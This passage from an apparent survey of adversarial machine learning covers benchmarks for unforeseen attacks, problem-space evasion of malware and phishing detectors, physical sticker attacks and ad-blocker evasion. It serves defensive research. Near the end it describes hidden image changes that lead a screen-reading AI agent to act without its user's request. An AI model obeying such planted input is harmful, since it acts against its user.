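| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, 2 levels | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
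| L-infinity, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, distance 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Robustness carries over only in part to attacks a network was not trained on. Training against L-infinity changes triples the score on six such attacks, from 14.0 to 42.3, but this closes only about a third of the gap to 100. The best score against each single attack is above 80, and often above 90.

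Raising the L-infinity training budget above eight levels makes networks less robust to unforeseen attacks. Between 8 and 16 levels, the score against L-infinity attacks rises from 82.6 to 89.1, while the score on unforeseen attacks (mUAR) falls from 42.2 to 37.5. Someone who ran only the usual L-infinity test would choose the 16-level network, even though it is easier to fool in other ways. Lower overall accuracy may explain part of the fall in mUAR, but probably not all of it, because between 4 and 32 levels clean accuracy drops by 16% in relative terms and mUAR by 25%.

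Training against L2 changes worked better, improving the score on every attack except Fog. An L2 attacker can spread the distance of 2,400 evenly, changing each value by about six levels, or concentrate it in one area, as snowflakes and striped noise do. This may be why L2 training helped more against other attacks, although Kang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Newer networks, and an attacker who can choose

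In October 2023 a larger team, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, published a new version of the paper with 19 attacks, 18 of them new to the literature. Their score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks at medium strength, on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so it isn't comparable with mUAR. Four of the eight are Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor. The other four overlay wood-grain rings (Wood), imitate a corrupted image (Glitch), scatter coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope) and blur the picture into blocks (Pixel). A study with human viewers checked that the altered pictures still showed the same things.

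| Model | Clean accuracy | Under L-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
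| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The last three are newer and mostly larger networks than ResNet-50. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and it has the highest UA2 without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under L-infinity attack, yet its average on the unforeseen attacks is almost twice that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude from such cases that Lp robustness is not necessary for unforeseen robustness.

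The conclusion holds for the average scores, but these networks differ in design, size and training data as well as in whether they were adversarially trained. Adversarial training still helps when the networks are more alike. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters has a UA2 of 9.7%, while the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base, which is about the same size, has 22.3%.

Averaging also treats the attacker as picking a method at random. A real attacker would pick whichever method works, so the last column of the table is more relevant. If an attacker can use any of the eight methods, the model's accuracy can't be higher than its lowest figure, and it may be lower because the attacker can switch methods from one picture to the next. The best network in the table would therefore have at most 14.2% accuracy. Adversarial training and large-scale pretraining leave models weak against different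 attacks. The L-infinity-trained ViT-base holds up fairly well against JPEG changes (52.6%) but poorly against polygons (8.1%), while DINOv2 gets 14.3% against JPEG changes and 46.2% against polygons.

### Changes that preserve only the content

All of these attacks still limit the size of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues removed that limit and required only that the picture keep its content, as it must for someone trying to get an abusive picture of a particular person past a website's filter. They tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST digit classifier, which was trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break this defence within that limit.

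Their program marked as foreground every pixel within two steps of a bright one, and treated the rest as background. It left the foreground alone and changed the background however it liked. The digit stayed readable, and the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. For ordinary photographs, an attacker could mark out the background by hand. (Printed patches, which an attacker puts beside or on a real object, rely on much the same idea.)

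A second attack needed no knowledge of the model. The program drew a line across the digit at a random angle and submitted the image, repeating this until the classifier made an error. The median number of submissions needed was six.

A larger Lp budget wouldn't help, because a ball big enough to include these altered digits would also contain pictures of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues therefore think better defences under the standard rules are unlikely to stop such attacks.

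MNIST is a poor model of a photograph, and its plain black background gives the attacker unusual freedom, but simple changes also work on ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* that rotating and shifting an image is enough to fool a classifier. They found the angles and shifts by brute-force search. Kaufmann and colleagues' Elastic attack moves pixels in a similar way. L-infinity training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under that attack only from 4.4% to 11.8%.

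### When adversarial training pays

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images should count as making a system less secure, unless its designers can say who will attack it and how. They base this on the test set attack, which uses only unaltered pictures. They reason that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger part of the input space should only be easier to attack.

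Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate subsection. Goodfellow argues that security depends on whether a model's errors are easy to find, whether they recur and whether they fool many models at once, and that the amount of input space where the model errs is usually irrelevant. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered picture per original, so the pictures it can produce have zero volume in the input space. Even so, an undefended model gets most of them wrong, and anyone can produce them on demand. Goodfellow also argues that a standard test set doesn't represent the conditions in which a model will run. The designer should estimate the mixture of conditions with and without an attacker, because assuming there is never an attacker is too optimistic and assuming there always is one is too pessimistic.

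The figures in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make it possible to do this calculation. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training:

| Training | Clean pictures | Under PGD (white-box) | Under Square Attack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

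Adversarial training raises the error rate on clean pictures from 6.93% to 17.40%. Someone submitting random clean pictures would need about 14 attempts on average to find one that the ordinary network misclassifies, and about six for the adversarially trained network.

Now suppose that a share q of all inputs comes from attackers who run PGD within the budget, and the rest are clean. The two networks are equally accurate overall when

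0.9307(1 − q) + 0.0225q = 0.8260(1 − q) + 0.5159q

The solution is q ≈ 0.175, so adversarial training classifies more images correctly overall only if more than about 17.5% of inputs come from the modelled attack. If attackers have only black-box access and use Square Attack, the threshold rises to about 21%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%.

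This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true in real systems. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the first threshold falls from 17.5% to about 2%. A bank might well accept that tradeoff, but a photo-sorting app probably wouldn't.

The calculation also assumes that attackers use the attack the model trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 imply that L-infinity training raises overall accuracy against the 4/255 L-infinity attack if attackers supply at least 36% of inputs. Against the average of the eight unforeseen attacks, they would have to supply 72%, because the model loses the same clean accuracy but gains much less robustness. For the newer ConvNeXt networks, the threshold for unforeseen attacks is about 38%, because they lose less clean accuracy and more of their robustness carries over.

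### Training against more kinds of change

An obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once. At each step, Kang and colleagues' joint method attacks an image in two ways and updates the network on whichever version has the higher loss. Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training alone and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9.

Training against a combination of attacks sometimes worked less well than training against one. A network trained only on Elastic changes, at strength 4, scored 81 against Elastic and 36 against L-infinity. When Kang and colleagues added L-infinity changes of eight levels to its training, both scores fell, to 65 and 35. The joint method comes from Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 paper *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, which proves that in a simple statistical setting there must be a trade-off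 between robustness to different types of change.

Later methods have done better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested one that trains a second network to generate useful noise for the classifier to learn from. It scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, and they give 21.4% as the best result from training on a single Lp norm. But elsewhere in the same paper, Lp-trained networks of the same design score between 41.5% and 45.8%, so the real gain may be closer to five points than to thirty. Another method, which takes less computation, combines L-infinity training with PixMix, which mixes training pictures with other images. At a budget of 4/255, it raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

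Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) tried to replace the Lp norm with a measure closer to human perception. Their perceptual adversarial training counts two pictures as close if they activate the inner layers of an image classifier in similar ways. During training, the attacker may make any change that keeps the picture close to the original in this sense, including recolouring and slight warping. In Kaufmann and colleagues' test on 100 ImageNet categories, a model trained this way scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best Lp-trained model.

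In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) question whether the attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests were unforeseen. They observe that the perceptual attack used in training was stronger than all the others tested and already contained a large part of them. They therefore propose a stricter definition, under which an attack is unforeseen only if the set of changes available to the attacker (T) contains all of the changes available in training (S) and others as well.

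They then ask when robustness on S will extend to T. Think of the network as a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, followed by a simple classifier that reads the list. The variation of h over T is the largest distance between the lists for any two versions of a picture that T allows, averaged over pictures:

V(h, T) = average over x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, for x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

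Dai and colleagues proved that moving from S to T raises the expected loss by at most ρ × σ × V(h, T), where ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final classifier can change. The loss therefore rises little if no permitted perturbation moves the features far.

The defender doesn't know T, so it can't measure V(h, T). It can only reduce the variation over S and hope that this also keeps the variation over T small. Dai and colleagues need an extra assumption to link the two, and if an attacker can submit anything, the variation over T may be very large. Adding a penalty for variation to perceptual training gave a modest gain, raising the score in Kaufmann and colleagues' test from 26.2% to 29.5%.

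More recent work lets the defender change the model after deployment. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a company that trains its model against Lp attacks and deploys it, after which a research group publishes a new type of attack that defeats it. The company needs to update the model quickly without losing robustness to the older attacks. The paper proposes what it describes as the first dedicated defence for this setting. The defender no longer has to foresee every attack, but attackers can still exploit a new one until the model is updated, and the defender can only respond to attacks it has heard about.

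### More data, pretraining and natural shift

Larger training sets have helped modestly against unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues tested two versions of an ordinary network, ResNeXt-101, one trained on about a billion images and the other on roughly a thousandth as many. The larger training set raised mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which randomly blends simple alterations of each training picture, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without extra data and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

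Kaufmann and colleagues found a larger benefit from improvements in design and pretraining. The second generation of ConvNeXt added a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. At 198 million parameters, it scored 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for the first generation. Size also mattered, as the smallest second-generation network, with 28.6 million parameters, scored 9.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast these gains with Lp robustness, which ordinary training has hardly improved.

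The quality of training data may matter more than its quantity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four versions of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions. The four had the same architecture but different training data. Adding data without controlling its quality brought minimal benefit, and a version trained on 400 million examples beat one trained on a much larger collection under two of the attacks, which cover pictures with geometric patterns. All four were trained on large datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how CLIP would do with little data.

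Real inputs also change without an attacker, as when a camera is replaced or a new test set comes from a different source. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most models made little progress on natural shifts. The main exception was models trained on larger and more varied datasets, which did better in several cases but still fell far short of closing the accuracy gap between the standard and shifted test sets.

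Tests with random or natural image changes measure something different from tests with optimised attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a model's accuracy under common random corruptions, such as blur and noise, correlates with its accuracy under random versions of their attacks. When they optimised the attacks, the pattern of results looked more like the one for Lp attacks. A model that copes with real snow may therefore still fail on simulated snow optimised to fool it. Good Lp robustness also does not guarantee good performance on photographs from a new source.

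### Weaknesses that robust models share

Training many models to be robust in the same way may also give them the same faults. Attackers who can't inspect a private model could then develop an attack on a public robust model and use it on the private one.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks*. They took 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and prepared attacks on eight small models to use against sixteen larger ones. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and used a method designed to transfer well between models. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images.

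| Attack prepared on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained targets did better than the ordinary ones against attacks prepared on ordinary models, but they did much worse against attacks prepared on other adversarially trained models. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

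Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a budget of 16/255 can overstate transfer, because a change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse many models even if they share no particular weakness. They cut the budget to 4/255 and counted only pictures that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

Under these rules, attacks prepared with PGD on one of four robust classifiers fooled the others only 5.8% of the time on average. PGD succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time even with full access to the target, so the 5.8% transfer rate is still evidence of some shared weakness. Attacks prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in only 0.4% of cases. Similar robustness training therefore made attacks transfer, at least to some extent, in a way that a shared architecture alone did not.

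The problem was much worse for purification defences, which try to clean a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. Some blur or compress the picture, while others add noise and then remove it with an image-generating model. When Wang and colleagues prepared their attack against the classifier alone, the altered pictures got past eight such defences only 5.0% to 32.8% of the time. When they prepared it against the classifier with a ninth purifier in front, the rates rose to 58.0% to 96.2%, although the attack program never queried the other eight. The attacker had a copy of the classifier, which a real attacker might lack. Still, keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching among several at random, would have given little protection.

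The dispute over budgets is mostly about why attacks transfer. A small budget is better for testing whether two models share a weakness, but an attacker who can upload any picture can use a larger one, and Wang and colleagues also saw strong transfer at 16/255. Attacks prepared with plain PGD on a robust network fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for attacks prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50. Publishing a robust model therefore gives attackers a better tool against other people's ordinary classifiers, even though robust training may make the model's owner safer.

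## Malware, network traffic and physical objects: attacks that must work in the world

Anyone who uploads a picture can set every number the classifier reads. A malware author has less direct control, because the detector converts the program into a list of numbers and the author may be unable to change one without changing others. The altered program must also still do its harm. Researchers use the term "problem-space attack" for an attack that changes the real object and leaves it working.

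### From a program to its features and back

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what replaces the Lp bound when the altered object must still function. For example, the object z might be an Android app that steals banking passwords. The DREBIN detector checks which permissions, web addresses and other components the app contains, and records 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent. This feature mapping, φ, produces the app's feature vector, x = φ(z). DREBIN multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results and classifies the app as malware if the total is above zero.

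An attacker who works only on features looks for a change δ that makes the detector accept x + δ. The malware author needs a sequence of edits T to the app itself:

find T such that the detector labels φ(T(z)) harmless and T(z) satisfies Γ

Γ stands for four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it means for the password-stealing app |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | The author may be able to add code, but deleting code could break the app |
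| Preserved semantics | The app must still steal passwords, which the author checks by running tests |
| Plausibility | An analyst who opens the app should see what looks like a normal one |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edits must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code |

Γ does not limit the size of the change. An attacker could double the app's length if it still worked and looked normal.

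The mapping φ makes the search hard because it can't be inverted. Many different apps can share a feature vector, and many feature vectors match no working app, so the malware author can't compute the ideal features and then derive the program from them. Code that adds a wanted feature also usually needs supporting code, which adds more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η, so the author ends up at x + δ + η. Suppose the app's total is +1.0 and the author adds a feature with a weight of −1.5. By itself, that feature would lower the total to −0.5, and the app would pass. If the supporting code adds features worth +0.7, the total is +0.2 and the detector still catches the app.

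Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack requires a feature-space attack among the feature changes that Γ allows. They also prove that such a feature-space attack is sufficient if the attacker knows edits that produce every one of those changes exactly. Someone who uploads an image file meets that condition, but a malware author usually doesn't. A detector's failure on altered feature vectors therefore doesn't prove that a working app can get past it. A defender can still prove the detector safe by showing that it withstands every feature change that a working app could produce, including the large ones.

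### Evading a hardened malware detector

Pierazzi and colleagues then built such an attack and tried it on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked the malware detector DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their program copied pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware. The copied code never ran, but the detectors counted its features. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors.

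Every app that the program could process evaded both detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, usually after less than 100 seconds of editing. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, which makes it more robust by an Lp measure. But one piece of copied code can add many features at once, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and make-up from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how well the defence works.

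Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, did no better than the original against a skilled attacker, and it missed more unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 unaltered malware apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. An attacker who changed nothing would have got past Sec-SVM 31% of the time, compared with 10% for DREBIN.

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the research software crashed. Both detectors also inspect code without running it, so other kinds of detector might do better. One alternative is a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never make an app look less suspicious, so copying in harmless code doesn't help the attacker. This defence is based on what the attacker can do, regardless of the size of the change. However, Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier version for Windows malware lowered the detection rate by 13% on average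 and raised many false alarms.

### Does cheap training protect against realistic attacks?

Adversarial training needs thousands of attacked examples, and working malware is slow to produce. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a defender could train instead on unrealistic attacks, which are quicker to generate, in tests covering three tasks and seven datasets.

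The text experiments used film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. DeepWordBug, the attack that needs little computation, misspells words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler, the realistic attack, replaces words with similar ones, turning the same phrase into "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the successful misspellings but only 7.3% of the successful word swaps.

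The network traffic experiments used three recordings of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one person's control. The detector's inputs are traffic statistics that must be consistent with one another. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. A realistic attack called FENCE obeyed these rules, but PGD, the standard gradient attack, ignored them.

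The seventh dataset consisted of Windows programs. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file and runs each new version on an isolated machine to check that it still works. The attacks that needed less computation altered only the feature vector.

The realistic text attacks took 3.8 to 4.7 times as long per example as the unrealistic one, and FENCE took 7.9 times as long as PGD. For malware, AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as PGD's 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, the 1,500 malware examples that Dyrmishi and colleagues used for training would take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

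The table gives the robust accuracy of each model under the realistic attack.

| Dataset | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
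| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic attacks, which takes less compute, protected botnet detectors as well as training on realistic ones, but it barely helped malware detectors. It also reduced the botnet detectors' ordinary performance less than realistic training did. The Neris result is the most convincing of the three, because that detector worked well before the training but failed completely under attack. The Rbot detector's perfect score is weaker evidence, because it separated botnet from normal traffic only a little better than chance.

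For text, training on unrealistic attacks achieved between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on realistic attacks did, depending on the dataset and the attack. Training on TextFooler also protected against PWWS, a different word-swapping attack. On the offensive tweets, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 18.45% to 44.95%, compared with 28.01% for training on misspellings. In these tests, robustness carried over well between realistic attacks but poorly from an unrealistic attack to a realistic one.

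Training on more low-compute examples didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained the text models on four times as many misspellings and raised the number of low-compute malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, with no lasting gain. Making the low-compute attack follow some of the rules didn't help either. Training on examples from MoEvA2, a malware attack that obeyed every feature constraint the researchers had written down, left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening.

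To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how far and in what direction each attack moves an input. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measured distance as the size of the change divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest ordinary example that the model correctly puts in the attacker's target class.

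| Dataset | Similarity of direction | Distance, cheap attack | Distance, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware result fits this explanation well. PGD changed almost every feature slightly, while AIMED made changes about 2,000 times as large in a different direction, many of them to the list of system functions the program uses. A detector trained on PGD's small changes had no training examples resembling AIMED's programs.

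Direction and distance don't explain why training on easily computed attacks worked so much better for botnets than for text. The two text attacks matched in direction about as closely as the two botnet attacks did, and they matched better in distance. On Neris and Virut, FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD, yet training on PGD gave complete protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the word swaps spread over a larger region than the misspellings, by 72% for positive film reviews, so training on misspellings left much of that region uncovered. They also found that both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The botnet detector seems to have had one main weakness, which either attack could expose.

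That account is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing the results, and it rests on three tasks, each with a different kind of model. It is also awkward to use, because a defender needs some realistic attacks before comparing directions. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest capturing examples from past attacks and then designing low-compute attacks that resemble them.

### What each change costs the attacker

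Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would keep their changes small in the defender's feature space, since they care about those features only when doing so helps them. They add that an imperfect malware classifier can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter. An Lp norm can't represent this, because it measures the size of a change, not the difficulty of making it. For example, the operator of a fake banking site can install a new security certificate within a day, but can't quickly make a domain registered last week several years old.

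Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, assigned effort scores to such changes. Their data described 11,055 websites by 30 features, each scored −1 for suspicious, 0 for neutral or 1 for legitimate. Raising a surface feature such as the certificate by one step counted as one unit of effort, meaning up to a day of work. Raising an infrastructure feature such as the domain's age by one step counted as four units, meaning several weeks. Moving from suspicious to legitimate therefore took two units for the certificate and eight for the domain's age. A search program then found the set of changes with the lowest total effort that would get each detected phishing site accepted.

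The four classifiers tested were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on unaltered sites. The median cost of evasion was two units for all four, so the more accurate models were no harder to evade. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the changes, depending on the model.

Allagan and colleagues prove that if a share α of detected sites can evade with one change at the lowest price, then at least that share can evade at that price, whatever the type of classifier. This is nearly true by definition, and because α can differ between classifiers, the proof doesn't rule out a better one. The fact that four quite different classifiers had the same median is stronger evidence.

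Removing easily changed features helped only when it left attackers no easy way to evade detection. Allagan and colleagues cut the list to eight features, mostly infrastructure, and assumed that attackers had no time to make a suspicious infrastructure feature fully legitimate. With three of the classifiers, 17% to 19% of phishing sites then could not evade detection within the budget, but accuracy on unaltered sites fell by five to six percentage points, to about 90%. Every site could still evade the fourth, logistic regression. The list still included the certificate, and nearly all the easiest evasions began with it.

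The researchers estimated the prices themselves, and they acknowledge that the dataset is old and omits modern signals such as how a page looks. Doubling the prices of surface features doubled the median cost but left the same three features at the top. The precise costs may not apply to a current detector, but its owner could still use the method to find which features to stop relying on.

An altered site may be impossible to build even when its price is low. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns rules from the data, such as which feature values never occur together, and then searches for low-cost changes that obey them. Earlier researchers had reported that such rules reduced an attacker's success on phishing data to 60%. CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under the same type of rules, so some of the safety that the rules had seemed to provide came from the weakness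 of the earlier attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to carry out the attacks by hand on 11 real phishing pages that their own detector had caught. The best versions of CaFA worked on six of them (about 55%) without changing how the pages looked. In this test, the learned rules gave no advantage over changing as few features as possible, because they missed some subtle links between features. The sample is small, but it shows a gap between satisfying the learned rules and producing a working page. Real phishers also have options that neither study modelled, and those who attack deployed detectors need not search for the smallest change.

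### Stickers, spectacles and fallen signs

A printed sticker has to work from different angles and distances and in different light. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes a method for designing stickers that do. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign classifier give the wrong label chosen by the attacker in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

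A driverless car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its result in its title. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), that paper tested the same sticker attack on the best detectors of the time. Fooling a classifier was therefore not enough to show that a car would miss the sign, although, as "currently" implies, better attacks might still succeed. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the sign untouched.

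Lp norms describe the stickers poorly. A black sticker on white lettering changes some pixel values by almost the whole range and leaves most of the picture alone, whereas an L-infinity attacker makes slight changes everywhere. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether Lp defences would still help against the stickers. They simulated the stickers on digital pictures of 40 stop signs and ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps.

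Under the strongest sticker attack, the undefended classifier recognised 25% of the signs. L-infinity training raised this to 42.5% and randomised smoothing to 62.5%. Against L-infinity attacks, the kind used in training, with a budget of eight levels, L-infinity training raised accuracy across all types of sign from 24.7% to 86.8%, so only part of its benefit carried over to stickers.

For face recognition, the Lp defences sometimes made matters worse. The next table gives accuracy when the attacker covers part of a photograph with a square patch.

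| Network | No patch | Patch covers 5% | Patch covers 10% | Patch covers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 9.76% |
| L-infinity training | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 23.54% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 24.68% |
| Occlusion training | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 81.24% |

Using the L-infinity-trained network to stop small patches would have lowered accuracy under attack by more than 30 percentage points. On road signs, however, L-infinity training improved accuracy at every patch size. An Lp defence therefore has no predictable effect on patches.

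Wu and colleagues proposed occlusion training, in which the attacker places a rectangle wherever it does the most harm during training and fills it with the most harmful pattern it can find. This also raised accuracy under the stop-sign attack to 90.5%, though accuracy on ordinary road signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. The defender had to know that the attacker would cover a small part of the picture, but didn't need to know the exact shape in advance, since the real stickers were not single rectangles and the method also worked against patterned spectacle frames.

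Training on a narrower attack may give no such benefit. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) trained face-recognition models against one sticker and then attacked them with another. The training changed the attack's success rate by at most 3.06%. Wu and colleagues probably got a better result because they searched for the worst pattern and position each time, which exposed their network to a much wider range of attacks.

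Lp training sometimes works against attacks outside its threat model. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tong and others that found it could protect malware classifiers against attacks that keep the malware working. Together with the botnet results, this shows that training on unrealistic attacks can be useful, but defenders have to test it against the attack they expect.

A perfect defence against stickers on road signs would do little for a driverless car if attackers have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of knocking over a stop sign, which defeats the classifier every time, in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over by accident, and a car must cope with fallen signs, missing signs and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. A designer who has solved those problems has also limited the harm that a misread sign can do.

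The example is strongest when the attacker only wants a crash. Stickers could still appeal to someone who wants automated cars to fail while human drivers stop, since people would take the stickers for vandalism and the sign might stay up for weeks. But the attack works only if the stickers fool the car's whole vision system and the car has no map or other sensor that reveals the junction.

A similar comparison applies to the patterned spectacles that researchers designed to make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if a guard is also checking faces at the door, the attacker would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which could fool both the guard and the camera.

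### When the change has to be invisible

In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that people can't detect. Four months later, *AdVersarial* described a case close to this, perceptual ad blocking. Ordinary ad blockers inspect a web page's code, which publishers can disguise. A perceptual ad blocker instead analyzes the page as the user sees it and removes whatever looks like an advertisement. To get past it, a publisher has to fool an image classifier without spoiling the advertisement.

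The standard small-perturbation threat model fits attacks on ad blockers that recognise ads by their appearance. The publisher chooses the image file, so camera angles and lighting don't matter. Anyone can install the ad blocker and study it. The advertiser wants customers to see the ad as designed, and so prefers the smallest change that works. *AdVersarial* presents attacks that misled seven ad detectors with a 100% success rate. In one attack, a user posts an altered picture on Facebook and the ad blocker removes someone else's post. The paper concludes that the resulting arms race probably favours publishers over ad blockers.

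Strictly speaking, the 2018 claim still holds, because a publisher who couldn't make the change invisible would probably accept a slightly odd border or a redesigned logo, and viewers have no original to compare it with. But the case undermines the broader suggestion that small-change attacks don't matter in practice. The publisher controls the image file, so any tiny change that fools the classifier in the laboratory would also work here.

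Invisibility can also matter to people protecting themselves. An image cloak is a slight change that someone makes to a photograph before posting it, so that friends see a normal picture but face-recognition software can't match it. An invisible watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software identify where a picture came from. Both are useless to their owners if they ruin the picture, so a limit on visible change is realistic in these cases.

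A person using a cloak is at a disadvantage because they have to move first. Once the photograph is public, its owner can't alter the copies that others have saved, while the face-recognition company can retrain its software on cloaked pictures or wait for a better model. The cloak therefore has to withstand software that doesn't exist yet. A watermark has the same problem with people who want to remove it. They need to keep the picture attractive but not identical to the original, so a watermark that survives only changes within a small Lp budget offers limited protection.

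Another possible case is an AI agent that operates a computer by reading images of its screen. An attacker could post a picture with hidden changes that lead the agent to take an action its user never asked for. The changes need to be invisible if the user is watching the screen or a moderator checks the picture before it appears. Otherwise, the attacker can use an obvious image or plain written instructions, and an Lp defence would not protect against either.

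## Attackers who may submit any input: game-playing programs and language models

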